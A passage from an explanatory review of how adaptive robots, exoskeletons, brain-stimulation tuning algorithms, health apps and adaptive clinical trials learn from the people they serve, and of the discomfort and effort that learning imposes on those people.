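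The robot asks for help if G is greater than the predicted workload of a question multiplied by a scaling factor. Otherwise it picks a movement itself. Suppose the best movement might succeed as little as 50% of the time and the second-best as much as 90%, so the gap, G, is 0.4. With a scaling factor of 1, the robot asks a person for help if the predicted workload is 0.36, but not if it is 0.45.

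The researchers fitted a linear model to the ratings to predict the burden. The model takes into account the recent questions, their type and difficulty, and what else the person was doing, so the predicted burden can change after a run of questions. Most earlier methods for deciding when to consult an expert use a fixed penalty.

LINUCB-QG assumes that the person knows the best movement, but someone who has never fed themselves may not.

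Banerjee and colleagues tested three versions of the robot with 19 people. Each version served plates with one piece each of banana, carrot and cantaloupe, and could try each piece up to three times. When the robot asked for help, the person answered aloud.

| Version | Foods picked up, out of 3 | Questions per plate | Change in workload score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 2.00 | 0 | −0.02 |
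| LINUCB-QG | 2.53 | 1.74 | +0.21 |
| Always asks | 2.68 | 3.00 | +0.39 |

LINUCB-QG, which chose when to ask for help, picked up 26% more food than the robot that never asked, and according to Banerjee and colleagues it increased workload 47% less than the robot that always asked. It mostly asked about the banana, which it handled badly on its own. It asked about 3.3 questions for each extra piece of food it picked up compared with the robot that never asked. The robot that always asked needed about 8.4 further questions for each piece it gained over LINUCB-QG, so LINUCB-QG avoided the questions that would have helped least.

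Eighteen of the 19 participants were aged 19 to 31 and had no mobility limitations. The other was a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, who reported a low workload with all three versions. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because giving the spoken answers was easy, or because this person was used to asking for help in daily life. One participant can't show how disabled users in general respond, but the result is a reason not to assume that they all find questions more tiring.

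### Fewer questions, more failed bites

Before the trial, Banerjee and colleagues ran the algorithms on recorded attempts to pick up 16 foods, and tested them on banana and carrot. They used three workload models, fitted to different groups from the ratings study. The food and the robot's abilities were the same each time. These are the results when the designer gave successful feeding a weight of 0.7 and low workload a weight of 0.3:

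| Version and source of its workload model | Foods it asked about | Success per attempt | Attempts per food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 0% | 0.292 | 3.5 |
| LINUCB-QG, people with mobility limitations and therapists | 33% | 0.336 | 3.1 |
| LINUCB-QG, all participants | 67% | 0.503 | 2.0 |
| LINUCB-QG, people without mobility limitations | 87% | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Always asks | 100% | 0.727 | 1.5 |

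The robot's success rate per attempt was half as high with the model for people with mobility limitations as with the model for people without them, and barely higher than if it had never asked questions. In the simulation, LINUCB-QG did eventually pick up every food under all three models. But when the robot treats a person as easily tired by questions, it reduces that burden by making them sit through more failed attempts, about two for every bite.

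This may be the right trade for someone who finds answering exhausting, but the simulation probably exaggerates how often that is so. The two groups' average ratings differed by only 0.04, yet the models fitted to them make very different predictions. If workload starts at 0.5 and the robot asks about every food, the model for people without limitations predicts a workload of about 0.23 by the end of the meal, while the model for people with limitations predicts 1.0. The model for people with limitations is based on 705 ratings, compared with 4,272 for the other, and the researchers found that training only on this smaller group gave less accurate predictions in the version for the real robot.

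The result also depends on the weight the designer gives to successful feeding. When Banerjee and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.8, the robot asked about 80% of foods under the model for people with limitations, and success per attempt rose to 0.560. They describe the weight as a preference that varies between users, so a real device would need to let each user set it.

Leaving disabled people out of the data would not solve the problem. In another simulation, the robot used the model for people without limitations to decide when to ask, while the researchers used the model for people with limitations to calculate the burden. The robot asked about more foods than one trained on everyone's data (73% compared with 67%), succeeded less often per attempt (0.434 compared with 0.503) and imposed a higher workload. These figures are averages of only three runs.

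### Bed bathing and the digital twin

A person being fed by a robot can refuse a badly aimed spoonful, but a robot that washes someone in bed has to touch them, often in several places at once. To wipe an upper arm, it may have to reach across the person with its arm resting on their torso and shoulder. Easing the pressure on the shoulder can increase it on the stomach. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that learns which parts of the body to protect first when it can't keep every force comfortable.

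PrioriTouch starts with a conservative default, a limit on the force for each part of the body:

limit = 0.7 × (force at which that part starts to hurt) × (how often people chose that part ÷ how often they chose the most popular part)

The pain data come from earlier research on collisions with robots. The choices come from a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, 49 of whom reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home-helper robot and marked where on the body they would accept its touch. The limit is 35% of the pain threshold for a body part chosen half as often as the most popular one, and 7% for a part chosen a tenth as often.

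The formula uses people's willingness to have a robot touch a place as a measure of how much force they can comfortably take there, but the two are different. Respondents rarely chose the buttocks or genitals as places for a robot to touch, so the formula allows only very light pressure there. A carer has to wash these areas, and very light pressure may not get them clean. The limit could also be too high for someone with a sore shoulder. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that what people report in advance can differ from how contact feels, and that comfort changes with posture, clothing and fatigue, so the robot keeps learning during the bath.

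When the person complains, for example by saying "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot slightly lowers its limit for the abdomen and records its position and the forces at that moment. It then moves its arm to a safe position and sets up a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and the person's body, positioned as they were when the person complained. A contextual bandit tries different orders of priority in the simulation until it settles on one that works, and the robot resumes washing with that order.

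The twin replaces only some of the exploration on the person's body. It can predict how protecting the stomach would change the force on the shoulder, but only the person can report that the stomach hurts, and they learn this from a contact that is already uncomfortable. The person therefore still bears the contact that triggers each complaint, but avoids the many trials that would otherwise follow it.

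People also have to wait during the pauses for simulated learning, which averaged 52 seconds and fell to about 30 as the estimates improved. In a real bath, five complaints could mean lying wet and undressed for an extra two and a half to four minutes. An inaccurate twin adds to the discomfort. When Madan and colleagues made the twin's model of the body fit only 75% as well, the robot needed 12% more feedback, which they call a modest increase. With a real person, much of that extra feedback would be complaints.

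Exploring directly on the body would probably be much worse. A reinforcement-learning method that learned corrections to an existing controller still hadn't reduced excessive forces after 20 minutes of training. In simulated baths with three invented users, PrioriTouch exceeded the comfort limits less often than a robot with a fixed order of priorities or one that always prioritized whichever limit was exceeded most. The fixed order was sometimes faster, but less comfortable.

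Eight people then let a real robot wipe ground coffee off their arms and legs, and seven preferred PrioriTouch to the version that attended to the largest excess. Their ratings suggest that better cleaning was the main reason. On a five-point scale, PrioriTouch scored 3.06 for task performance and the other version scored 2.53. The scores for comfort (4.82 and 4.65) and safety (4.65 and 4.59) were nearly equal and close to the maximum. None of the eight had visible mobility limitations, but they had been told to keep still and act as if they did.

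How users complain also affects the burden on them. In a separate test with 11 young adults without mobility limitations, ten preferred describing their discomfort in words to telling the robot how many newtons to change the force by. They also found using words less mentally demanding and less irritating. A person who can't speak would need another quick way to complain, since any delay prolongs the contact.

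### Finding a comfortable way to walk

An exoskeleton wearer can't judge a gait without trying it. Much of this research uses Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, whose 12 motorised joints let a person with paralysed legs walk. Engineers compute a library of stable gaits in advance, so the wearer mainly has to find out which ones are comfortable. Researchers have no good substitute for asking the wearer, because they often tune other exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, and an Atalante wearer makes no effort to walk.

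*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoSpar, an algorithm that learns which exoskeleton gaits a wearer prefers. The wearer walks with one gait and then another, and reports which was better. They can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar uses these answers to estimate how much the wearer would like every gait in its library, including untried ones, assuming that similar gaits feel similar. It picks the next gait by Thompson sampling. The wearer compares each new gait only with the previous one, because wearers had trouble remembering more than two.

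CoSpar becomes too slow when a gait has more than a few adjustable features, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LineCoSpar, in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. In each round, LineCoSpar draws a random line through the best gait found so far and considers only gaits on that line and those it already has feedback on. This let the researchers adjust six features at once, including the length, width and duration of a step and the tilt of the pelvis.

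Both algorithms increasingly concentrate on gaits that the wearer seems to like. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, had a different aim, which was to map a wearer's opinion of the whole range of gaits and so learn what makes walking comfortable. That means trying more gaits that the wearer may dislike, for the sake of knowledge that could help other people. ROIAL limits this by asking the wearer to rate each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good. "Very bad" means so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never want to repeat it, and the algorithm tries to avoid the region where such gaits lie. It treats a gait as acceptable if

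(estimated rating) + λ × (uncertainty) > (boundary of "very bad")

Suppose the boundary is 0.3, and an untried gait has an estimated rating of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.4. With λ at 0.45, the value Li and colleagues give for their human trials, the rating plus λ times the uncertainty is 0.38, so the wearer may have to try the gait. With λ at −0.45, the sum is 0.02 and the algorithm avoids the gait. SafeOpt, the safe-exploration algorithm described earlier, uses the pessimistic estimate. Li and colleagues consider that too cautious here, because an occasional bad gait is tolerable. In their own simulations, however, the algorithm with the cautious value predicted preferences about as well as one that could try any gait. Some of the discomfort in the human trials may therefore have been avoidable.

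The fourth study used eWalk, a lighter device that assists only the hips of people who can already walk. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked each wearer to compare 12 pairs of assistance patterns on a treadmill. Each wearer walked for 20 seconds with each pattern and had five seconds between them, so the comparisons took about nine minutes of walking, plus the time to answer.

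| Method | Wearers | Trials per wearer | Result of the final check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoSpar | 3 | 20 gaits | All three ranked three test gaits in the predicted order |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 30 gaits | Wearers preferred the predicted best gait in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| ROIAL | 3 | 30 gaits | Most of 10 predicted ratings per wearer were within one category |
| eWalk | 8 | 12 pairs | Most preferred their own pattern to altered ones, but four failed the check when its rise times changed |

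The algorithms evidently learn something. The six LineCoSpar wearers preferred the predicted gait to a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons, and coin tosses would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. Four wearers preferred the predicted gait every time and one did so three times out of four, but the sixth spent about an hour testing gaits and then preferred a random gait three times out of four. Bad luck could explain this, since a wearer with no preference would do as badly in four comparisons 31% of the time. Still, neither the wearer nor the researchers could be confident that the hour had been worthwhile.

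ROIAL's check is lenient, because predicting "neutral" every time would be within one category whenever the true rating was bad, neutral or good. The CoSpar check was also fairly easy, because the three test gaits had the highest, average and lowest predicted comfort.

Ramella and colleagues reduced the risk of discomfort by limiting the timing of each push and its peak, which they kept between 5 and 8 newton-metres although the motors can produce 32. All eight wearers chose a hip-extending push that peaked near the earliest time allowed. This suggests that some might have preferred an even earlier peak, which the limits ruled out.

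Starting a new wearer on settings that earlier wearers liked would save trials for most people, but it might not help those with unusual preferences. Tucker and colleagues fitted a formula for comfortable walking to five of their six wearers at a time and tested it on the sixth. It predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the choices of five wearers, but only 12.5% of the choices of the other, who preferred a steadier gait with the body's weight balanced over the feet. A new wearer with the same taste would start with a gait chosen for other people and would probably need more trials to reach one they liked. The researchers recommend that designers produce a variety of gaits instead of looking for one that suits everybody.

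### Explaining preferences in words

Repeated comparisons are tiring, particularly for people with severe impairments. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tried replacing them with ordinary comments. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to a person in a wheelchair. Each participant used three methods, in varying order, to give preferences about the robot's speed, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

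| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All of it |
| Comparing every pair of settings | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated the comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every measure. One person was so tired after the comparisons that their ratings of the next method, free comments, raised the whole group's average effort and frustration scores for it. A device that asks for too much feedback can therefore also make the person's next task harder.

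Free comments could be as short as 4 words, and the longest was 226. A language model uses a standard framework from occupational therapy to infer the need behind a remark such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" It then writes rules, for example that the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when it approaches from the side. The system produces ten versions of the rules, and a second language model selects the one with the fewest structural faults. If every version has faults, the system stops so that a human can review them.

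Two experts found that the rules reflected all 42 preferences the system had inferred. Three occupational therapists judged the rules to be safe and faithful to the users' comments, and the participants generally agreed that the settings suited them. However, nobody lived with a robot that followed the rules, and Shankar and colleagues didn't test whether these rules were better than ones based on the questionnaire.

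The advantage over comparisons is also smaller than it looks, because the study used the most laborious version, which compares every pair. LineCoSpar used at most 29 comparisons and the eWalk study used 12, because their algorithms select what to compare. Shankar and colleagues argue that even selective methods are too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they didn't test one. The questionnaire was a stronger alternative to free comments. It was two minutes faster, though participants rated it as slightly more demanding mentally and physically. Somebody also has to write a new questionnaire for each new thing the robot can do.

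This system learns before the robot starts work and doesn't adapt afterwards. That spares the user from experiments during use, but one of the therapists' criticisms was that the robot wouldn't reduce its announcements as the user became more comfortable. The user would have to ask for fewer. Everyone in the study could speak or type, and Shankar and colleagues warn that the method may make more errors for people who depend on slower or less reliable ways of communicating.

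### When learning looks like failure

Teaching a robot can be tiresome both because it asks many questions and because the user may see no improvement after answering them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that this can happen even when the algorithm is learning well. Many algorithms choose the options whose ranking would reveal the most about the user's preferences. These tend to be options that the algorithm currently rates as equally good, because it can already predict how the user would rank the others.

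Suppose a robot that hands over objects has nearly learned that a user likes fast movements, but not whether they care about the height of the handover. To learn this, it may offer several movements at the same medium speed but different heights. The user's choice is informative, but they have already asked for speed several times and see only mediocre movements. Dennler and colleagues show that with this approach, the quality of the options can fall to near zero just as the algorithm's estimate becomes accurate. A user who concludes that the robot is ignoring their answers may then give up.

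An alternative called CMA-ES offers options close to its current best guess and moves that guess towards the ones the user ranks highest. The options improve visibly, but they are often so alike that the user can't tell them apart, which makes the rankings unreliable. Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches in CMA-ES-IG. It generates many options around the current best guess, sorts them into groups of similar ones, and shows the user the option at the centre of each group. The user therefore chooses between clearly different movements that get better over time.

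The researchers tested the method by having people teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot, Blossom, to make expressive gestures. They report that non-expert users preferred it to the leading alternatives. A more pleasant process could make people less likely to give up, even if the robot makes just as many mistakes.

### Who did the testing

The live tests of the feeding robot, PrioriTouch and the four exoskeleton methods had 47 participants in total, with anyone who took part in two tests counted twice. Only one is known to have had a mobility limitation. This matters less for eWalk, since hip exoskeletons like it are also meant for healthy people. Nearly everyone who tested the other devices didn't need them.

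Disabled people mostly took part without any contact with a robot. Fourteen rated questions online, 49 answered the survey about touch, and ten watched videos. There is a good case for starting with healthy volunteers, because they can more easily pull away from a robot arm or leave an experiment, and testing on people who depend on a device raises harder questions about consent.

Studies with healthy volunteers may not show what the intended users would bear while a robot learns. A healthy volunteer can eat something else if a feeding robot drops a banana slice three times, but a person who can't move away from a washing robot has to rely on it to retreat when they complain. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences from the able-bodied people who tested their exoskeleton, and Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions about gait preferences require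 studies of people whose legs are completely paralysed.

If the results carry over to disabled users, those users will benefit from discomfort that volunteers have already gone through. If they don't, the robot will have to repeat much of its exploration with the first disabled users, who will be less able to stop it than the volunteers were.

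## What do patients bear while a medical system adapts to them?

Researchers can test a feeding robot on students first, but they don't implant electrodes in healthy people's brains to practise tuning them. They test brain stimulation algorithms on patients, so these studies show more directly what the intended users go through.

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to an implanted pulse generator. The pulses can relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but a clinician first has to choose which electrode contacts to use and how strong, frequent and long the pulses should be. Clinicians usually do this by trial and error, which can take 50 hours or more according to *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021). A sensor can measure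 tremor, but often only the patient can report tingling or a change of mood.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next setting

Bayesian optimisation is a way to search for a good setting with few trials. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the results so far, usually a Gaussian process, the curve-fitting method that SafeOpt also uses.
2. Use the model to predict the result of every possible setting, with a margin of uncertainty.
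3. Calculate how useful it would be to test each setting.
4. Test the most useful one on the patient and add the result to the data.

A common measure of usefulness is expected improvement. If a lower score means fewer symptoms, the expected improvement of a setting x is

EI(x) = E[max(best score so far − score at x, 0)]

Suppose the best tremor score so far is 2.0. The model predicts 1.9 for setting P, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2.2 for setting Q, with a standard deviation of 0.8. P probably beats the current best, but only slightly, and its expected improvement is 0.11. Q has a 60% chance of being worse than the current best, but it could also be much better. Its expected improvement is 0.23, so the algorithm tests Q.

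The formula counts every disappointing result as zero, so it treats scores of 2.1 and 3.8 the same, although the patient would notice the difference. Unless the designer adds a penalty or a limit, the patient's discomfort during a failed trial does not affect the choice.

### Less stiffness or a better feeling

Louie and colleagues tested this method on two people with Parkinson's disease, a man of 53 and a woman of 39. Each held a handle that a motor turned back and forth, and the researchers measured stiffness by the forearm's resistance. They varied only the frequency of the pulses. The first visit took about four hours and covered frequencies from 10 to 185 hertz in steps of 5. The man couldn't tolerate anything above 155 hertz, so he went through 30 frequencies, while the woman went through all 36. The second visit, months later, took about two and a half hours and covered four fixed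 frequencies and eight that the algorithm chose.

The algorithm found the same best frequencies as the full search, 155 hertz for the man and 185 for the woman. These were the highest that each had tolerated or tried. After each test on the second visit, the researchers also asked whether the patient preferred the new setting or the previous one, considering both symptoms and side effects. A model fitted to those answers estimated that the man preferred 70 hertz and the woman 89. Frequencies near these gave about 80% of the greatest reduction in stiffness.

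A system that relied on the stiffness readings would have left both patients on a setting they didn't like. Louie and colleagues suggest that higher frequencies may have had effects the handle couldn't detect, such as difficulty finding words. The evidence for the preferred frequencies is thin, because it comes from 11 comparisons per person among settings the algorithm had picked for a different purpose. Still, both patients' answers showed the same pattern.

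The reduction in trials is also less impressive than it looks. Testing at equal intervals did about as well as the algorithm, though Louie and colleagues expect the algorithm to do better with more features to adjust. The second visit also relied on the limits of tolerance found on the first, so a new patient would still have to discover those limits.

Much of what these patients went through came from the measurement. They had taken no Parkinson's medication for at least 16 hours, and the researchers switched off the stimulation for an hour before testing. Each frequency then needed about four minutes to take effect. Louie and colleagues say the untreated symptoms made it hard for participants to finish the session.

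### Five days of testing for one woman's pain

In the second case, the algorithm optimised only the patient's preferences. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* (Dastin-van Rijn, König and colleagues, 2021) reports the treatment of a 45-year-old woman who had developed severe facial pain after several strokes. She said it felt like constant electric shocks, and more than a dozen drugs had failed. Surgeons placed electrodes over two areas of her brain, one that controls movement and one involved in working memory, and she spent five days in hospital while the team tried settings.

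The most unpleasant testing in the report came on the second day, before the algorithm ran, when the team varied the electrode contacts, strength and frequency by hand. The patient experienced twitching, numbness, difficulty speaking, itching, pulsing, heat, cold and "a void of feeling", and her pain ranged from 5 to 8 out of 10. The team used her reactions to choose one pair of contacts in each area. The algorithm could start with a safer and more promising range of settings because she had already put up with the worst ones.

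On the next two days, it tried 21 settings in the first area and 17 in the second. For each one, she chose the strength she liked best and ranked the setting against earlier ones. The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling with a penalty for settings that use a lot of power, to save battery. Her pain fell from 8.5 to 2 with the best setting in the first area and to 0 with the best in the second. In a blinded comparison on the fifth day, stimulating both areas worked better than stimulating either alone. A month later, she reported pain no higher than 2.

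For her, five days of testing were worthwhile if the relief lasted. But the report covers one patient and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the algorithm did better than a clinician would have in the same time. The team also planned to keep searching for better settings remotely after she went home, where no staff would be with her during any unpleasant trial.

### Automatic tuning with a safety limit

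Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, built a system that changes a patient's stimulation by itself and measures tremor with a smartwatch. They tested it on 15 people, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor. After each setting, the patient rated any side effects as none, mild, moderate or severe. The system then calculated

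score = (tremor with the setting − tremor without stimulation) + penalty for side effects

Tremor was rated from 0 to 4, and each setting's score was the change in tremor plus a side-effect penalty of 0, 1, 4 or 5. Lower scores were better. A setting that cut someone's tremor from 3 to 1 scored −2 with no side effects and −1 with mild ones. With moderate side effects it scored +2, which is worse than no stimulation. The researchers chose these numbers so that no reduction in tremor could make up for a moderate side effect. That is probably a sensible starting point, but a patient who would gladly accept a tingling arm to be able to write again had no way to tell the system.

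In the first phase, which had ten patients, a clinician set the maximum strength for each group of contacts in advance. The second phase had seven patients, including two from the first, and the system found the limits itself using a version of SafeOpt. It began at 1 volt. In the standard electrode arrangement, it could raise the strength by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt no side effects and by half a volt after a mild one. After a moderate or severe one, it stopped increasing the strength on those contacts. The formal constraint ruled out only severe side effects, so trials that caused moderate ones still counted as "safe".

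The system needed an average of 15.1 settings with the clinician's limits and 17.7 when it found its own. The difference probably understates the testing needed to find the limits, since the 15.1 doesn't include the settings the clinician presumably had to test to choose them.

The automatic settings reduced tremor about as much as the settings clinicians had chosen for the same patients before the study. In the first phase, two patients preferred the automatic setting, three preferred the clinician's and five had no preference. In the second phase, three preferred the automatic setting, one preferred the clinician's and three had no preference. The patients knew which setting was which. Two of them had worse tremor on the automatic setting, probably because their tremor was worst when writing or drawing and the system hadn't tested it during either task.

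All these patients already had a setting that worked and could return to it afterwards. A patient with a new implant has no such setting, and would depend more on the algorithm being designed to choose settings cautiously.

### How many settings a patient has to try

The table compares the studies in patients. In *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients*, Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that combined sensor readings with a clinician's ratings of several symptoms.

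| Study | Patients | Settings tested per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Louie and colleagues, full search | 2 | 30 and 36 |
| Louie and colleagues, algorithm | 2 | 12 |
| Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues | 1 | 38, in two brain areas |
| Sarikhani and colleagues, clinician's limits | 10 | 15.1 on average |
| Sarikhani and colleagues, system's own limits | 7 | 17.7 on average |
| Gülke and colleagues | 10 | Median of 37, for both sides of the brain |

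Gülke and colleagues' patients spent a median of 1.7 hours on the search, after at least 12 hours without medication. For 15 of the 20 brain hemispheres, the algorithm found its best setting before it stopped. Stopping at that point would have cut the median to 27.5 settings and 1.4 hours, but nobody knows during a search that the best setting has been found. The researchers note that only less severely affected patients, who could manage several hours without medication, took part. The results therefore leave out the people for whom such a session would be hardest.

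The numbers in the table are low partly because each algorithm searched only a small set of options. Newer electrodes, which can steer current in different directions, allow between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ configurations, according to *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a review of 239 studies by Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026). The review reports that Bayesian optimisation needs 15 to 18 trials where an exhaustive search needs 25. Those figures match the ones from Sarikhani and colleagues, who took the 25 from an earlier study of different patients, so they don't summarise many trials. The review also reports that safe optimisation cut side effects from 12% to 5% in dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. It again cites Sarikhani and colleagues, but their study included no one treated for dystonia, so it doesn't support the claim.

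None of the systems in the review had reached routine clinical use, and only about 6% of the studies reported a prospective evaluation. The studies also hadn't systematically examined whether patients find such systems acceptable. In *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain that searching for the right settings is hard to avoid because a treatment may work only with a particular combination of brain target, frequency, current and timing. They call patients the "primary burden-bearers" of implanted devices.

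The search may also fail when the benefit is small compared with ordinary variation in a patient's symptoms. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) reports simulations with up to 1,200 measurements per patient, in which standard methods often missed the best setting if it improved the outcome by less than 0.3 standard deviations. The methods kept returning to the edges of the permitted range, because the model has less data nearby and its predictions there are more uncertain. Some of those edges are the strongest settings the safety limit allows, which are also the most likely to feel unpleasant. A model adjusted to avoid the edges worked for effects as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

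Fleming, Pont Sanchis and colleagues (2023) point out in *From dawn till dusk* that even after a search finds the best setting, that setting can change as the disease progresses and with the body's daily rhythms. They propose an algorithm that tracks these changes, so some testing would continue for as long as the patient has the device.

One way to reduce the testing is to use data from earlier patients to predict a good setting from where the electrodes lie. Roediger, Dembek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary treatment in a randomised crossover trial, *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location*.

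### A toothbrushing app that learns from everyone

Health apps burden each person much less, but they can learn from many people at once. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. They used an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day a contextual bandit decided whether to send a message to their phone before they usually brushed, for a total of 140 decisions per person.

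The algorithm used the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many messages they had received and whether they had opened the app the day before. Its reward was the quality of the next brushing, measured in seconds and adjusted for the message's effect on later behaviour. The adjustment, which the team had described in 2023, subtracts a penalty for sending another message to someone who has recently had a great many, and the penalty starts sooner for people who are already brushing well. The burden of messages therefore counted only if it seemed likely to make people ignore later ones, so someone who found the messages irritating but kept brushing well would have looked like a success.

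The probability of sending a message always stayed between 20% and 80%. Without these limits, the algorithm could have got stuck, as a greedy algorithm can, and the researchers would have lacked the data to check its choices. Exploring this way puts a small burden on each person. Someone who gained nothing from the messages would still have received about 28 over the 70 days, and someone who always benefited would have missed about as many.

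All participants shared one model, which the system updated every Sunday. People joined a few at a time, so data from earlier participants helped choose the messages that later ones received. Trella and colleagues checked the decision to pool by rerunning the trial in a simulation based on its data. People brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds, by the trial's measure of quality, with a shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate models. At the 25th percentile of participants, the result was 43.0 seconds either way, so the people who brushed worst gained practically nothing from pooling.

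The software also broke down several times. An automatic monitor detected the faults and switched to one of three fallbacks the team had specified in advance. When the learning service went down in November and January, affecting 23 and 24 people, their phones used the last schedule they had received. This worked because the system sent each phone a full 70-day schedule every day instead of a single decision. When the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each message by the equivalent of a coin toss. When data were faulty, it left them out of the next update. The coin toss kept the trial running as registered and the data usable, but it was not a conservative default for users, who might have been better off with no messages.

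Because of a separate error, the researchers couldn't include in their analysis the data from seven participants, who had gone through the same weeks of messages as everyone else.

Trella and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had learned anything by comparing its estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which messages made no difference in a given situation. It had apparently learned that messages help in the evening when someone has been brushing badly, has received few messages and hasn't opened the app. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning when someone is already brushing well and using the app. The algorithm seemed to be learning that messages help in the morning when someone has been brushing badly, but the simulations showed that this was probably chance. An app that acted on a chance pattern would send people extra messages for no reason. The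 team left the question of whether Oralytics improved brushing overall to the trial's main analysis.

Piette and colleagues (2022) enrolled 278 US veterans with chronic back pain in a ten-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy. In one group, an algorithm chose each week between a 45-minute call with a therapist, a 15-minute call and an automated message, and learned from the patients' step counts and reports of how much pain interfered with their lives. The other group had a full call every week. A wrong choice by the algorithm could leave a patient without adequate therapy for a week. After three months, the algorithm's group had done at least as well on average with less than half the therapist time, but that average doesn't show whether some patients needed calls they didn't get.

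### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

The same tradeoff between present and future patients arises when doctors compare treatments. An ordinary trial keeps assigning patients in fixed proportions, often half to each treatment, even as the results begin to favour one. A response-adaptive trial changes the proportions as results come in, so that more patients get the treatment that is doing better. Bandit algorithms work the same way, and the warfarin simulation applied the idea to doses. The system learns what works, not what a patient wants. In the following case, it was clear without asking that the parents wanted their babies to live.

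In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, in newborns whose lungs were failing. ECMO takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it. The trial used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which chooses each baby's treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. The researchers then add a ball for the treatment a baby received if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

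The first baby was assigned to ECMO and lived. The second had a one-in-three chance of conventional treatment, received it and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and every later survival on ECMO shifted the odds further toward ECMO. By the tenth baby, the chance of conventional treatment was one in eleven. In total, 11 babies had ECMO and all survived, while only one had conventional treatment.

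The rule worked as its designers intended, exposing only one baby to the treatment that did worse. But many doctors and statisticians weren't convinced by a comparison with a single baby. If the two treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be the conventionally treated baby. Critics also thought that this baby might have been sicker than the others.

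A second trial, in Boston, assigned babies evenly to the two treatments until four had died on one of them, then gave all later babies the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO. Of the next 20 babies, who all had ECMO, 19 survived. Some statisticians argued that the first trial and earlier experience with ECMO had made it wrong to assign any more babies to conventional treatment. Others replied that doctors could not responsibly adopt an invasive treatment based on one control patient. The researchers added to the dispute by choosing not to ask the parents of conventionally treated babies for consent to the trial.

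Doubts persisted until a British trial, published in 1996, split 185 babies almost evenly between conventional treatment and ECMO. Of the 92 given conventional treatment, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 given ECMO. If ECMO would have worked as well for the first group, about 24 of their deaths were avoidable.

The adaptive rule protected the babies in the first trial, but it produced so little evidence that later trials had to put more babies at risk to get it. A less extreme rule, such as one that never lets the chance of either treatment fall below 20%, would have put more babies at risk in Michigan but might have put fewer at risk afterwards. Oralytics used limits of this kind for messages about toothbrushing, where they are much easier to justify.

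### Predicting what a patient would want

When a medical decision depends on the wishes of a patient who is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In a 2006 review of studies that put the same hypothetical choices to patients and their relatives, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives gave the patient's answer only 68% of the time. Making these decisions also distresses many relatives, sometimes for years.

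In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an alternative, the patient preference predictor. It would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences in different circumstances to predict an individual patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and past decisions.

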